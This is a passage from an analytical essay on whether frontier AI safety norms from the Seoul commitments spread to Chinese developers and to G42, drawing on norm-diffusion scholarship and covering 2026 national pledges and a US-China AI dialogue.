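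The pledge may have had little to do with the curbs on offensive cyber uses. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot, which was not among the seventeen original signatories, was also curbing such uses of its Kimi models. A simpler explanation is that Chinese models had become good enough at hacking to worry their developers. The newsletter also reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, almost two years after its cloud business promised to set up a safety team. The department could be a late result of the pledge or a response to that year's risks.

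## Did a safety norm cross between the blocs?

A safety norm crossed only in part. Chinese industry adopted much of the vocabulary of the Seoul commitments and some of the procedures, but not the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. G42 adopted all three on paper, in a document that Western advisers helped write. Whether either case counts as norm diffusion depends on how strictly one defines the term, and the literature on norms defines it fairly strictly.

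### What it takes for a norm to spread

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm involves a shared sense of what people ought to do, so anyone who breaks it usually has to justify doing so. In the 1990s the United States explained at length why it still needed land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign that a norm against mines was emerging, because without one the United States would have had no need to explain.

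Their test gives an odd result for the Seoul signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave reasons for doing so. Zhipu does not appear to have explained why it missed the deadline for its safety framework. Anthropic broke its word more openly, but unlike Zhipu, it behaved like a company that expected disapproval. Perhaps hardly anyone in China had asked Zhipu about the missed deadline, which would suggest that the norm had not taken hold there.

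Norms that succeed tend to spread in three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few states. Once about a third of states have accepted the norm, many others may follow because they feel pressure to conform or want status. Eventually people take the norm for granted. For example, twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. This theory is about states, so it applies only loosely to companies. No such surge followed the Seoul commitments, which gained only four more signatories in two years.

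It also matters who adopts a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, though they add that a norm can spread without every critical state, as the ban on land mines did after the United States refused to join. Open-weight models are a harder case because a mine treaty protects people wherever armies obey it, whereas a limit on dangerous models achieves much less if one capable developer ignores it and releases a model anyone can download. DeepSeek and Alibaba are therefore critical in this sense, and neither has signed the Seoul commitments.

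*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) says that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. It assumes that each government decided independently unless the evidence shows otherwise. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) adds that diffusion is a process, while convergence is one possible outcome. If a Chinese and an American developer both start red-teaming because of embarrassing failures in their own models, their practices have converged without diffusion.

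*How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the people who receive a norm. In what Acharya calls localisation, local actors rework a foreign idea to suit their own beliefs and practices, attaching it to something they already do and pruning the parts that do not fit. In the 1990s, for instance, the South-East Asian governments in ASEAN took a European idea of common security, recast it as "cooperative security" and founded a new regional institution on it. They largely rejected another imported idea, which would have loosened their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. However, Acharya holds that the norm's core attributes must survive the pruning.

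### Four possible channels

Researchers usually group the ways in which a policy spreads under learning, imitation, competition and pressure. Each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | How it would work here | What would show it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | A developer adopts a measure because experience abroad suggests that it works | Citations of foreign results, followed by changes at home | CAICT cites OpenAI's risk levels; the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses British testing software |
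| Imitation | A developer wants to resemble respected peers, whatever the measure achieves | Matching form with little behind it, and interest that fades | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and TII signed but have published no framework |
| Competition | A developer wants customers or investors who value safety | Buyers who ask for it, and rivals for the same buyers adopting it together | No buyer is on record as asking about the Seoul commitments |
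| Pressure | A stronger party makes something valuable conditional on adoption | A condition in a contract, licence or law | American conditions on G42 concerned Chinese equipment and the security of chips |

The evidence for learning is strongest among Chinese testers. Software such as the British institute's Inspect is useful to laboratories whatever their politics, and they can see for themselves whether it works. A company cannot easily learn that a commitment to stop works, because no developer has publicly stopped under one and shown what harm it avoided.

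**Imitation** fits the companies that signed and then did little. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of anti-smoking policies in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, found evidence of all four channels and found that imitation of larger cities faded sooner than the others. If Zhipu and TII signed mainly to be seen alongside OpenAI, one would expect their interest to fade after the summit. But sincere signatories might have behaved the same way if nobody had reminded them of their commitments.

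Competition can spread a voluntary standard across borders. Gilardi describes research by Prakash and Potoski on ISO 14001, a certificate for managing environmental impact. Companies were more likely to obtain it in countries that exported heavily to places where it was already common. Zhipu's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate looks like a similar case.

Gilardi would rather not count pressure as diffusion, since it runs from the strong to the weak, but he includes it because many scholars do. If Washington had demanded a safety framework from G42 in return for chips, the framework would be evidence of American power more than of a norm spreading. No public document contains such a demand, so G42's use of Western advisers looks more like learning or imitation.

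### The argument for diffusion

One can set out the argument that a norm travelled from Seoul to Chinese industry in four premises:

1. The Seoul commitments came before the Chinese ones.
2. The Chinese text is too similar to the Seoul text for coincidence.
3. The Chinese drafters knew the Seoul text and worked from it.
4. Chinese companies then changed their behaviour because of what they had promised.

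The Seoul commitments came first, in May 2024, and the Chinese pledge followed in December, but the ideas in them are older. Singer and colleagues record that Fu Ying, the former vice minister who later championed CnAISDA, led work in 2019 on a set of principles that included safe and controllable AI. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The AIIA had also drafted an industry pledge by 2020, so Chinese companies were familiar with voluntary pledges before Seoul. Only the thresholds and the commitment to stop were new at Seoul, and the Chinese pledge includes neither.

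The second premise is weaker than it first looks, because the closest matches are in promises that American companies had already made in 2023. Gilardi recounts an unmistakable case of copying, in which Venezuela adopted Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela itself. Nobody has reported a similar mistake in the Chinese commitments.

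The drafters almost certainly knew the Seoul text, but none of them has said publicly that they used it. The evidence about CnAISDA is much better. Its representatives called it China's version of an AI safety institute, and the document they presented at its launch cited the institutes that other countries had founded to speed up evaluation, research and standard-setting. Britain had announced largely the same three functions for its own institute in 2023. A similar statement from CAICT about the December 2024 pledge would settle the third premise.

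The fourth has the least support. Eighteen companies disclosed their safety practices in July 2025, but nobody has compared these with what the same companies were doing before December 2024. A good test would also include companies that had not signed. Moonshot was not an original signatory, but it became more cautious about cyber risks at around the same time as Zhipu, which suggests the pledge was not the main cause.

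A defender of the argument could reply that a norm can exist before anyone obeys it. Finnemore and Sikkink advise researchers to separate a norm's existence from compliance with it, because otherwise they could never ask whether norms affect behaviour. The evidence for a norm then has to come from how companies justify their conduct and how others criticise it. Chinese companies have said very little to justify their conduct on thresholds.

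The Seoul commitments probably prompted the Chinese pledge, but there is much less reason to think they changed what Chinese developers regard as off limits.

### Common sources

The pledges may be similar because they were copied from the same source, and there are at least two possible sources. Francis Galton raised this objection in 1889 to a paper that compared the marriage laws of different peoples. He said that some of the peoples might have "derived them from a common source", in which case two similar customs would both be copies of a third.

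The norm had two sources, the American promises of 2023 and a group of scientists from several countries. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and business figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote an article on extreme AI risks that appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the governments announced the Seoul commitments. Some of the Chinese scientists who promoted the norm at home had therefore helped to formulate it abroad, so it is somewhat misleading to describe it as a Western norm that arrived in China.

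Acharya argues that a foreign idea is most likely to succeed when respected local people take it up, provided that nobody sees them as agents of outsiders. Yao and Xue fit this description well. Yao has a public letter of praise from President Xi, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

Chinese policy may also have been heading towards such a pledge anyway. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. An industry body under a ministry would have had good reason to produce something in the following months, even without Seoul. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

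These three explanations account for different parts of the Chinese text, and none rules out the others. Domestic policy explains the commitments on data and infrastructure, which have no real counterpart at Seoul. The American promises of 2023 could explain the clauses on transparency and on AI for social problems. The Seoul commitments best explain the text's timing and form.

Singer and colleagues treat the creation of CnAISDA as a case of ideas spreading between political systems without a formal international institution. For CnAISDA itself they are probably right. But they also recommend a model of "parallel evolution guided by common technical understanding", which describes two sides learning from common sources at least as well as it describes ideas spreading from one to the other. If Chinese and Western experts read the same test results and draw the same conclusions, neither side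 has to follow the other. This may be good for safety, because an agreement based on shared evidence does not depend on China's willingness to follow a Western lead.

### Words, procedures and limits

Much of the disagreement about whether the norm crossed comes from treating it as a single thing. Two developers can share vocabulary, a way of working, or a rule about what neither may build. Such a rule is by far the hardest of the three to spread.

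| | Shared words | Shared procedures | Shared limits on what may be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese industry pledge | Many, mostly from Seoul's list of good practices | Safety teams, red-teaming and disclosure, aimed mainly at reliability and security | None |
| Zhipu | Signed the Seoul text in full | Incident response and some internal protections | Promised; no public threshold, but one delayed release |
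| MiniMax and 01.AI | Signed the Seoul text in full | No framework published | Promised; no public threshold |
| G42 | Signed the Seoul text in full | Framework, safeguard levels and a committee; no sign of the promised external review | Biological and cyber thresholds; no published results |
| TII | Signed the Seoul text in full | No framework published | Promised; no public threshold |

The Chinese pledge is a fair example of localisation as far as procedures go. The AIIA and CAICT took on new tasks, such as collecting companies' disclosures, but kept their old aims, which is roughly what Acharya says to look for. They linked red-teaming to existing Chinese concerns about reliability and data.

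The Seoul commitments were meant to have each company decide in advance what it would refuse to release. Chinese industry kept the testing but dropped the refusal, which was the core of the norm, so its treatment of limits does not count as localisation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which sets yellow and red lines, would be a much better case of localisation if a developer adopted it.

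This comparison could be criticised for treating the Seoul commitments as the only standard. Acharya criticises scholars who assume that a global norm is good and that local resistance to it is backward. The objection has some force, because the Seoul text neglects data poisoning, which is a real danger. But the missing limit matters wherever the idea came from, because people anywhere can download a Chinese open-weight model.

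G42's case is almost the reverse. A distinction that Gilardi takes from Kurt Weyland's work on pension and health reform in Latin America helps to explain it. Countries apply a general principle, such as efficiency in health care, in different ways, but they tend to copy a specific model, such as Chile's privatised pensions, almost unchanged. The Seoul text is closer to a principle because each company sets its own thresholds. METR and SaferAI gave G42 something closer to a model, and G42 adopted it with every element that METR looks for.

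A document written with outside help can be good, but there is a risk that too few people inside the company depend on it. Research on labour rights, also described by Gilardi, found that trade with countries that protect workers well improved a country's laws more than its practice. G42's record looks similar so far, since it wrote down its thresholds within nine months but has still not named an external auditor. The Chinese pledge commits companies to less, but its ties to the industry ministry may make it harder to abandon.

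### A step towards Seoul, or a substitute for it?

Singer is optimistic about the Chinese version because of a precedent. Two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, it released the Global AI Governance Initiative, its own statement of how the world should govern AI. Singer writes that China regards the two as complementary and often praises Bletchley. By the same reasoning, the December 2024 pledge would have prepared Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments.

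The example shows that China can issue its own text and still sign a foreign one. It is weaker evidence that the first made the second possible. The two came only two weeks apart, so officials must have been working on both at once. Beijing may also have issued the Initiative partly as a hedge, to have an alternative in hand before it endorsed a British document.

Later events also count against the pattern. At Seoul, six months after Bletchley, China signed none of the government texts, and fourteen of the seventeen companies behind the Chinese pledge have still not joined the Seoul commitments.

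On the sceptical reading, domestic commitments replace international ones. A company that has signed in Beijing can tell its own government that it takes safety seriously, and then has little reason to accept a stricter foreign promise with a deadline. Chinese diplomacy offers some support for this reading. On the day the 2025 Framework was released, the World AI Conference also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan calls for timely risk assessment, "categorized and tiered management" and a system of risk testing, and it names the United Nations as the main channel for global digital governance. It does not mention the Seoul commitments or any point at which a developer should stop.

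At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which would provisionally be based in Shanghai. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that China's diplomacy was increasingly about spreading the use of AI and that frontier safety was a secondary priority.

But the action plan encourages companies from different countries to cooperate on safety and proposes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. China also presented CnAISDA on the sidelines of a Western-led summit, outside the UN system that it usually prefers. And the sceptical reading assumes that the fourteen companies that stayed away would have signed at Seoul if there had been no Chinese pledge. Nobody knows whether they would have, and none of them has cited the domestic pledge as its reason for staying away.

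So far the sceptical reading fits most of the companies better, whether or not anyone intended a substitute. If Alibaba or DeepSeek published a framework with thresholds, that would be good evidence that Singer was right about the direction of change and wrong only about its speed.

### National pledges in 2026

American companies now have a national pledge too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a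 committee of each company's board.

All six companies that signed the accord had already signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the six is Chinese, Gulf or European. The accord sets a higher standard for outside checks than the Seoul text, which lets a company report that no outsiders take part. But these are procedures, and a company could follow them all and still release a model that its own auditor considered dangerous.

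Voluntary pledges seem to be becoming national again, as they were at the White House in 2023. National pledges are attractive because a president can summon executives and a ministry can turn a promise into a rule, whereas the British and Korean hosts had no power over most of the companies on their list. But a Chinese company and an American company could each keep their national pledge without sharing a threshold, or even a test. G42 has no comparable Emirati pledge to sign, and if it becomes an American company in 2027, it could be invited to join the American one.

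In the same week, the US and Chinese governments moved in the other direction by agreeing to a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new forum would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". The statements otherwise nearly match. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

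*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He was speaking on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and also warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

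In January 2025, Singer hoped that companies on both sides would put up "temporary scaffolding" until their governments built something permanent. Instead, the companies' pledges have largely become domestic matters, and the governments are talking before any shared structure exists. An incident channel is useful, but it deals with problems only after they occur.

Pre-release testing is the more promising subject because Chinese and Western practices have already come closest there. Even if American and Chinese institutes adopted the same tests, they would still have to agree on the score at which a developer should withhold a model's weights.
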